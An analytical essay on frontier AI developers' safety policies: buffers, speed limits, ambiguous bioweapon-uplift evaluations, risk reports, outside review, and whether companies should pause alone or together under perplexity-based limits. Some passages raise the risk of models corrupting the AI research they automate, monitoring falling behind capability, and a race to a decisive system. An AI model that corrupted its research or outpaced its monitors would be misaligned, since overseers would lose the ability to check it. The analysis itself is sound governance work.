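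Forethought also proposes a speed limit, which addresses the shrinking buffer more directly. The company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its existing tests and oversight, then promise not to go faster. If that limit were ninefold growth a year, a 6x buffer would still last almost ten months, even if AI made 81-fold growth possible. The limit would not apply to a company that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious rival.

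In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would not be crossed if overall progress stayed steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This is a reasonable measure of warning time, since a buffer lasts just as long when the overall pace is unchanged. But it could miss the danger that models doing much of the research might corrupt that research. Forethought expects this danger to begin well before any large acceleration and wants protections to increase as models take on more of the work.

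### Do buffers only move the decision?

Critics object that a safety buffer causes false alarms and only brings forward the point at which the company must stop treating its models as safe under the old safeguards. A more sensitive test moves that point to a weaker model, so the company may pause for a danger that is still far away or never comes.

Deciding earlier reduces the harm a mistake can do. Without a buffer, a test that triggers slightly late leaves a dangerous model under inadequate safeguards. A true 6x buffer prevents this unless the company misses the danger by a factor of six. If a dangerous model did end up under inadequate safeguards, Anthropic planned in version 1.0 to lock down access to the weights and have its leaders consider deleting them.

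The objection about false alarms is stronger when each alarm stops training. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to pause while it investigated. If it found the test too cautious, it had to design new tests and get the board to approve a revised policy before training could resume. At the invented prices used earlier, a one-month pause would cost 40 units and a three-month pause would cost 120.

An alarm that only starts three months of early work costs 15 units. Eight such alarms cost 120 units, so the company breaks even if one of them comes before a real danger and saves it a three-month pause. The company can therefore use a sensitive test for starting work, but should use a stricter one for stopping training. Too many false alarms would still do harm if managers learned to ignore alarms.

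Nobody can measure the buffer precisely, as Anthropic conceded when it dropped the 6x figure. A buffer meant to be 6x might really be 2x or 20x, which at ninefold annual growth would mean anywhere from about four to sixteen months of warning. A company that already knows which safeguard it needs should not wait for such an uncertain signal before starting to build it. Anthropic began its ASL-3 work in 2023 without waiting for a test to trigger it, and OpenAI ran its biological safeguards on models that it still rated below High.

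## What should a developer do when the test result is unclear?

A company has to decide when to switch on a safeguard, or whether to pause if it doesn't have one ready. Companies wrote the early policies on the assumption that a test would settle both questions. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that its tests often had not settled them. It described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a developer cannot show whether a model's risk is low or high, and gave biological weapons as the example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a novice could use the models to make a weapon.

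### Why the tests stopped giving an answer

Many of the quick tests are exam questions about biology. Epoch AI, a research institute, analysed how eight AI companies test for biological risk and found that models quickly reach top scores on the public benchmarks. Even benchmarks built around practical laboratory skills leave out much of what makes real work difficult, so it is hard to tell from a top score how dangerous a model is.

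Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its new policy, includes these results for its strongest models.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% | Human experts scored 22% |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four | Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, beat it on none |
| Long virology task | Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 | Anthropic's threshold was 0.8 |
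| Planning trial with human participants | People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it | Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times |

The planning trial comes closest to the real danger. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, give or take 13 points. The threshold is 2.8 times the internet group's score, or 70 percent, which lies inside that margin, so the trial cannot show whether Opus 4 crosses it. Every participant also made critical errors.

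Even a clear result would not have settled how dangerous the model was. Anthropic does not know how skilled a likely attacker would be, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. For safety reasons, testers also have to use tasks that only resemble the dangerous ones.

### A trial of 153 novices

A more direct test is to put novices in a laboratory and see whether AI helps them. Anthropic ran a pilot of this kind with eight people in 2024, described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The participants with Claude did no better than those with only the internet. But both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts thought.

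A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks used harmless materials to model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught the participants any technique, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

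The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

That doesn't show that the models were useless. Far fewer people succeeded than expected, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. In a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and specialists to predict the rates, and they forecast 27 and 12 percent.

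Other results hint that AI helped a little. In the group with AI, 69 percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They estimated a roughly 86 percent chance that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

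The top of that interval is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but that threshold is a ratio of grades for written plans, while the trial's figure is a ratio of success rates in the laboratory. A model could improve a plan a lot and the laboratory work very little. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

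Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. People who are better at using AI might get more from the same models, and newer models might make fewer mistakes. But a real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

The trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, so its results described models that Anthropic had already replaced. Participants used models such as Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The last laboratory session was on August 22, 2025, and by the date of the preprint, February 18, 2026, Anthropic's strongest model was Opus 4.6.

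The trial by Hong and colleagues is very probably the "extensive wet-lab trial" that Anthropic says it supported, and the evidence for this is mainly that the funders match. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded the Hong trial, and Hong and colleagues also thank four Anthropic employees for their help. The dates fit less well, because Anthropic wrote about the study in the future tense two weeks after the laboratory work ended, and Karnofsky called the results of a large randomised trial "forthcoming" six days after the date on the preprint.

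### Activating ASL-3 without proof

Anthropic had to decide what to do about Opus 4 before the trial started. It had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but had noticed some improvement on the relevant tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to launch its next top model with the stronger safeguards, even if it had not shown they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults early.

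Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so in May 2025 it launched the model with a misuse filter and tighter security for the weights. Sonnet 4, which had improved less, kept the older safeguards. Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to the older safeguards if they were enough.

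By Anthropic's own summary, its policy required the higher standard for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so an unclear result was enough to require ASL-3. The policy was therefore stricter than Anthropic suggested when it called the step a precaution and said the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution.

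The provisional wording also left outsiders unsure what Anthropic had admitted. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused by the distinction between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treats as if it had, and asked whether this meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment by releasing Opus 4. A company can use such wording to apply the safeguards while avoiding any other duties that depend on a formal finding.

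Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had kept the safeguards anyway and extended them to four newer models. It had also stopped running the planning trial on its strongest models, which now get ASL-3 automatically. It reserves that expensive test for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards.

### When is it worth acting without proof?

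Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *B* the harm that an action would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the action. The company should act when

*p* × *B* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*B*.

Suppose the harm avoided is 100, in a new set of invented units. A safeguard that is ready and has a downside of 1 is worth using if the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 percent. A pause with a downside of 20 is worthwhile only if that chance is above 20 percent.

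At a probability of 5 percent, the company should therefore use the safeguard but not pause. In twenty such cases, the model would on average be dangerous in one. If the safeguard is ready, using it every time would cost 20 units and prevent 100 units of harm, even though it would be unnecessary in nineteen of the cases. Pausing every time would cost 400 units and prevent the same amount of harm.

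A company with a safeguard ready also needs to know much less about its model. It only has to decide whether *p* is above 1 percent, and a few worrying test results may be enough to do so. Otherwise it has to find out whether *p* is above 20 percent, which may take a trial that lasts most of a year.

A better test is also worth less when a safeguard is ready. If the probability of danger is 10 percent, a company that can only pause would proceed and face an expected harm of 10. If a perfect test identified the dangerous models in time, the company would pause in a tenth of cases, with an average loss of 2, so the test would be worth 8. A company with the safeguard ready would use it, with a loss of 1, so the perfect test would save it at most 0.9.

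These figures assume the safeguard works perfectly. If it prevents only 70 of the 100 units of harm, adding a pause can prevent at most the other 30, and is worthwhile only if *p* is above 67 percent. If the safeguard prevents very little, the break-even point for a pause is again close to 20 percent.

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 fits the rule. It had already built the safeguards, and it later said the burden on its operations was reasonable. It has also reduced the burden on legitimate users by exempting some of them from the filter, including up to 10,000 at one large life sciences company. Each exemption slightly weakens protection, so Anthropic vets the organisations first.

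The same kind of finding can disrupt a developer's work much more under a different rule. OpenAI's conclusion that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level was as tentative as Anthropic's wording about Opus 4, or its statement in the February *Risk Report* that it has "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. But the Critical level required OpenAI to halt development, whereas Anthropic only had to switch on safeguards it had already prepared.

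### The pressure to find that no line has been crossed

When crossing a threshold means a pause, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic over the higher thresholds, though he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund also accept that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare its thresholds crossed, which could have misled outsiders about the risk.

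Small judgment calls in the company's favor can change the decision even if nobody lies. Suppose an honest reading of the evidence gives a 25 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and the break-even point for pausing is 20 percent. The company should pause. But if the analysts give the company the benefit of the doubt on a few close questions and arrive at 18 percent, it proceeds. Two careful people could easily differ by seven points when the evidence is ambiguous, so an outsider would struggle to show that anyone had done anything wrong.

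If a safeguard is ready and using it means a loss of 1, the same analysts would have to get the estimate below 1 percent to change the decision, and they would gain very little by doing so. Early preparation therefore makes a risk assessment more trustworthy and reduces what the developer loses by being cautious.

The escape clause in Anthropic's old policy would not have removed the pressure. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on such a clause has an incentive to argue that its own model adds little to the risk from its rivals' models, even when that isn't true. Karnofsky also doubts that invoking the clause would have alarmed anybody. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

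### Who should judge the evidence?

Anthropic's main remedy is to separate the risk assessment from the decision to pause. Karnofsky argues that a Risk Report can describe the risk honestly because no particular conclusion forces the company to pause. The report covers the company's models as a whole, including those it uses only internally, and must consider both the risk that Anthropic adds and the risk if every developer behaved the same way.

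This removes one reason to understate the risk but leaves others. A company still has customers, investors and regulators who would prefer to read that the risk is low. Under the new policy, it also needs approval from the board and the Trust if it proceeds partly because rivals pose similar risks, and it can avoid this by finding that overall risk is low. Admitting the risk may also achieve less than pausing would. Williams and Freund expect that a report which calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies release would not cause the same public reaction as a pause.

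The February *Risk Report* rates the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty". Readers can't use either phrase in the break-even rule, which needs a probability. Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A safeguard that removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster on that scale would be worth up to $160 million, but one that removed a 1 in 10 million chance would be worth only up to $1.6 million. Many people would call both chances very low. If the report gave even a wide range of probabilities, outsiders would have something to check.

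Outside review has already caught mistakes that Anthropic missed. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

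METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own test results. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The miscounted answer may have been a simple mistake, though it favoured the conclusion that suited the company. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so the review seems to have had some effect. But the review came out in May, more than two months after the report, when the model had already been released, so it could not have stopped the launch.

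METR was willing to criticise a company with which it has close ties through Karnofsky. Reviewers with fewer connections are hard to find. Karnofsky says that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. He also thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices. Anthropic also worries that if a reviewer with access to secret information criticises it unfairly, it can't easily answer in public.

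Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made outside review compulsory only in narrow circumstances. According to Williams and Freund, the model must be "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and the report must be significantly redacted. They say that Anthropic is otherwise effectively "grading its own homework". Karnofsky accepts that the requirement should ideally start earlier. The company says it wants regular reviews well before they are required, but it can skip one when the evidence is awkward.

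A reviewer can also be overruled. The strongest remedy is to let someone who gains nothing from either answer, such as a regulator or an independent panel, make the finding. That removes the company's bias, but a panel that loses nothing from a pause may be too ready to order one. In the example above, it might pause at a 5 percent chance, at a cost of 20 units, to prevent 5 units of expected harm. The panel would also need access to unreleased models and enough expertise to interpret the tests, and most of that expertise is inside the companies.

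A company could instead let outsiders decide how likely it is that a model has crossed the threshold, and agree in advance what it will do at each level of probability. The laboratory trial offers a partial model. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before they started and their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI. The staff measuring the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the funders had no authority over the design. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original target. They still did not know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either one. An AI company that has to revise a threshold could likewise set the new one before anyone who stands to gain from the result has seen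 the model's score.

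## Should one company pause if its rivals will not?

A company that honestly concludes its model is dangerous may still not know what its rivals would do if it paused. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. The risk of a catastrophe depends on every developer of the most advanced models. Anthropic argued that if one of them slowed down to install safeguards and the others did not, less responsible companies would take the lead. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also feared losing its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

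The argument against pausing alone has three premises: rivals are close enough to overtake the company during the pause, they would keep going, and the pausing company is safer than they are.

### Are rivals close behind?

Whether a company should pause alone depends on how long the pause lasts compared with its lead. The company in the running example pauses training for three months. If its nearest rival is four months behind, the company still leads by a month when it resumes. If the rival is two months behind, the company ends up a month behind. It would then lose some sales, but it could still do useful safety research.

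Karnofsky thought the old policy might require a pause of several years at the next level. A pause that long would take any company out of the lead. The premise is therefore a good reason to drop a promise of an indefinite pause, but a poor reason to drop a promise of a short one. It is also a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause release, because the company's researchers can still use their best model.

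Companies have only a rough idea of how far ahead they are. Karnofsky says it is very hard for Anthropic to learn about its competitors' safeguards, and often about their capabilities, especially when a model is still in training or only in internal use. He therefore opposes a promise to pause unless Anthropic has evidence that rivals meet some standard, because such a promise might trigger a costly pause that nobody thinks is a good idea. But the same ignorance makes it hard for a company to be confident that rivals are about to overtake it. In April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead.

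### Would rivals keep going?

Karnofsky thinks some AI companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, and that better coordination would not change their minds. He therefore finds it too optimistic to describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does.

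The table gives invented payoffs for three kinds of rival.

| Rival | Both pause | Rival races while the other company pauses | Both race | Rival pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing partner | 3 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Rival in a prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Committed racer | −1 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The willing partner wants to pause if it trusts the other company to do the same. If *q* is the chance that the other company keeps its word, pausing is better when

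3*q* − 5(1 − *q*) > *q*, or *q* > 71 percent.

A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would break an informal agreement to pause but would welcome an enforced one. A rival committed to racing would reject even an enforced agreement, so only a government could stop it.

OpenAI's recent statements don't sound like those of a committed racer. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying in September that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that it cannot solve the problem alone and wants international coordination to enforce safety standards. In November, OpenAI wrote that its September pause on training and evaluating its most capable models had come at "a real competitive cost", and asked for common standards so that careful developers would not fall behind. Karnofsky had acknowledged in February that the situation might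 change, but his premise could still hold, because a single committed racer near the frontier can undermine a joint pause.

Companies can also bring about a race by believing that their rivals will not pause. A researcher known as davidad argued after Anthropic's announcement that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but that racing was the right move in 2026. Mowshowitz warned that endorsing this logic would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. In the example, a company that is willing to pause if the other does will pause when it is 80 percent confident that the other will. If talk of an unavoidable race lowers its confidence to 60 percent, it races instead.

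### Is the pausing company safer?

Any company can believe that it is more careful than its rivals. Karnofsky's evidence is that many people at Anthropic are making a genuine effort to reduce risk. Anthropic also ranked first when Stelling and colleagues graded companies' policies in 2025, but it received only about a third of the marks, and the policy they graded still contained the pause pledge. This evidence somewhat supports the claim that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, but not that it was careful enough.

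Being safer than a rival doesn't by itself justify continuing. Suppose a careful company's new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3 percent chance. The total risk is about 4 percent if both proceed and 3 percent if the careful company pauses. Continuing reduces the total only if it lowers the rival's risk by more than one percentage point, for example because the rival copies the careful company's safeguards. If that cut the rival's risk to 1.5 percent, the total would be about 2.5 percent, and the careful company would be right to continue.

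The calculation changes if the first to build a sufficiently powerful system gains control of what happens next. The careful company would then replace its rival instead of adding another dangerous model, and the risk would fall from 3 percent to 1 percent. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for a race to a single decisive system than for biological misuse, where a terrorist can try several companies' models. Even for misuse, a second unguarded model adds little risk if the first already gives the same help.

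### How the escape clause grew

In 2023, METR proposed an exception to pausing for cases where rivals were reckless. A developer could use it only if it both believed that other developers' continued scaling posed an unacceptably high risk and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Even then, METR wrote only that the developer might continue "in some scenarios".

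The developer would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would have to say clearly that the danger was immediate and came partly from its own systems, and keep working with governments on limits for everyone, including itself. The clause would let a company keep up with its rivals, but only after an admission that might lead a government to stop them all.

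Anthropic's first clause, from the same month, was narrower. It applied only in an extreme emergency, and ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified.

The clause in version 2.0 covered competition from a developer with weaker safeguards. The reasoning, as Mowshowitz quotes it, was that Anthropic would then add only a little to the risk by lowering its own safeguards. Anthropic kept part of METR's admission by promising to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own. But METR wanted the company to exhaust its efforts at regulation before using the clause, while Anthropic promised to make its case to the American government when it did so.

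Under version 3.0, Anthropic doesn't need an escape clause. Mowshowitz points out that the company can now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, even if its model adds a great deal to the risk. The old argument that its model would add only a little risk can't justify that, so Anthropic has to claim that it would do more good by staying at the frontier. If it proceeds with a high-risk system, it must use its Risk Report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors, and to describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. An honest report would contain much of the admission that METR wanted, but in a long technical document instead of a direct warning to the authorities.

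Karnofsky says the original idea never included getting responsible developers to slow down while others do not. He would now tone down METR's language about unacceptable and immediate risk. He thinks that if Anthropic had kept the old policy and used the clause at the last moment, other developers would have learned that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

### Would anyone believe the warning?

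A lone pause might change what others do. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred action on the collective problem. Publishing a warning in a report costs a company little, so a cynic can dismiss it as marketing. But a company loses money when it stops selling or training its best model, and it would be unlikely to do that for publicity.

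Karnofsky thinks that a lone pause by Anthropic would have backfired in the political environment of early 2026. The company still could not prove that its models were dangerous, so people would have thought it was raising a false alarm. Its rivals would have kept going and probably found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone pause, because nobody can accuse it of doing so only because it is losing. He also thinks competitors are more likely to accept a pause imposed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one.

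How much a pause would persuade people depends on how often they think the company would pause over nothing. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and believes the company would pause for 80 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones. After a pause, the official should put the chance of danger at

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31 percent.

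If the official thinks the company is alarmist and would pause for 60 percent of harmless models, the figure rises only to 13 percent. The lost revenue shows that the company is sincere, but not that it is right. A company that wants its pause to work as a warning therefore needs to publish its evidence or give it to a government body that can check it.

A pause triggered automatically by an old promise may also be less persuasive than one the company chooses. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. But in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says stopping because of the old policy would look as if Anthropic had sabotaged itself with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

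Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone could become the best option. He has a private document describing the circumstances in which it would be, but he has very low confidence that he could turn them into a reliable rule. They depend on the politics of the time and on who would find the evidence convincing. He objects to committing in advance, especially to pausing as soon as Anthropic believes its systems are dangerous, which he expects to happen well before Anthropic could convince anyone else.

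### The cost of withdrawing a promise

Some of the people most upset by Anthropic's change did not want it to keep the old rule. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable and should never have been published. He also thinks that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of breaking the rule later, but says that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't remove the consequences.

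People disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not secure itself against state-backed hackers. In an earlier exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously had not read the policy.

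Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that he never claimed Anthropic could not change them. That distinction is accurate, but a clear condition was of little use to people who wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop, because the company could remove it before it applied. Hubinger also says people should now put less weight on the theory behind these policies, because it relied on governments turning them into regulation, which he considers extremely unlikely.

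Karnofsky thinks people should judge a revision by whether it improves the policy, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, because he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. He was also surprised that critics gave so few specific examples of promises that people had relied on when making important plans. Habryka's account is some evidence of what employees said, but it is one person's recollection of private conversations.

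The withdrawal also matters for collective pauses. Mowshowitz thinks it made future trust harder between AI companies, and between companies and governments. In the earlier example, the willing partner needs to be at least 71 percent confident that the other company will stop. A company that has just withdrawn a pledge because it was too burdensome will find it harder to inspire that confidence, even if it had good reasons. It can make up for this by letting outsiders check its conduct, so that a partner doesn't have to rely on its word alone.

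### Calling for regulation

If no company can safely stop alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that stops them all. Williams and Freund say that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for such a rule, though they acknowledge that it has taken some steps and that the political environment is difficult.

Karnofsky reports that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and that they find it much easier to require things companies already do. He therefore hopes companies will adopt more safeguards that don't slow them down, so that governments can make these compulsory. This could produce useful rules about filters, security and reporting, but it is unlikely to produce a rule about pausing, because no company will already be following such a rule if its competitors don't.

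Karnofsky also considers how regulators might react to the new policy. They might decide that the industry-wide recommendations are empty talk, since Anthropic won't follow them alone, or that they cannot leave safety to the companies. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true and would rather regulators knew this. But political will depends partly on what the companies say, and a compulsory pause rule is easier to pass when a leading developer publicly asks for one.

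Despite these criticisms, Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy than they had been at first. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

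They also gave Anthropic credit for keeping its existing safeguards, for covering internal models in its Risk Reports, and for newly promising to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They suggested promises that Anthropic could easily keep alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

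Their three options leave out a promise to pause for a limited time. Anthropic could have promised to pause release for up to three months when a safeguard was nearly ready, or to pause training for no longer than its estimated lead over its rivals. Either promise would have avoided most of the competitive damage, and Anthropic would have been more likely to keep it than a promise to stop for as long as necessary.

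### How companies could pause together

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, set out a scheme in which a dangerous finding at one company leads the others to stop as well. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. The other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
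4. Developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose the company in the running example has to pause training for three months and its rival is two months behind. Under the scheme, both stop for three months and the company keeps its two-month lead, so it has much less reason to avoid declaring the danger. But a false alarm also stops everyone. If four companies each lose 40 units a month while paused, they lose 480 units in a needless three-month pause, compared with 120 if only one company stops. The company that declares the danger also has to reveal something about what its best model can do.

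Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first, companies pause voluntarily because of public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause if a model fails.

Antitrust law is the main legal difficulty. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. If several AI companies promised to hold back their models, that could look like such an agreement, even if the motive were safety. The versions with a pausing agreement or a shared auditor seem most exposed, because the companies make promises to each other. A company that stops only because of public pressure has made no agreement with its rivals, but it also has no assurance that they will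 stop. A legal requirement solves both problems if a government is willing to pass one. Otherwise, a government could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or supervise them itself.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei proposed collective restraint in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His three steps were outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

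The order makes sense because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so it gives up little if others refuse. Evaluators inside several companies could also tell each one whether the others were keeping to a shared limit, which would help with the ignorance Karnofsky complained about. In the earlier example, this information would raise a willing partner's confidence towards the 71 percent it needs.

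*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the essay also called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Such a limit differs from a responsible scaling policy because it applies before any test finds a danger. It gives companies more time to prepare safeguards, but they need a way to measure how fast each one is progressing.

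### A shared threshold based on prediction

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested such a measure on November 22. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average, over the tokens that actually come next, of

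−ln(the probability the model gave that token).

A lower score means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measured the scores on held-out data from its internal code and disclosed them, according to The Vanguard USA and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The table's third column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

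| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A capability threshold works only for dangers that people have thought to test for. A limit on perplexity could stop training before anyone had identified the new danger.

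Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He expects AI to help produce a surge of training advances as soon as 2027. AI will help with monitoring too, but Free Press Journal reports that he doubts monitoring will keep pace. In the earlier formula, *c* would shrink much faster than *s*, so the pause would get longer.

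On November 30, OpenAI built on the essay with two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which can rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI said the condition for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor what a model is doing, because it has found more capable models harder to monitor. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped write the piece, according to Anews.

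### Problems with the measure

Companies split text into tokens differently, which distorts the comparison. Suppose one company's model reads a passage as 100 tokens and scores 0.91 on each, for a total of 91. Another company's model predicts the whole passage equally well but reads it as 130 tokens, so its score is 91/130, or 0.70. That would put it in the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. The forum writer Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard and that they were not making a specific proposal. Measuring the total per character instead of per token would remove the distortion, though the companies would still need a common set of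 test data.

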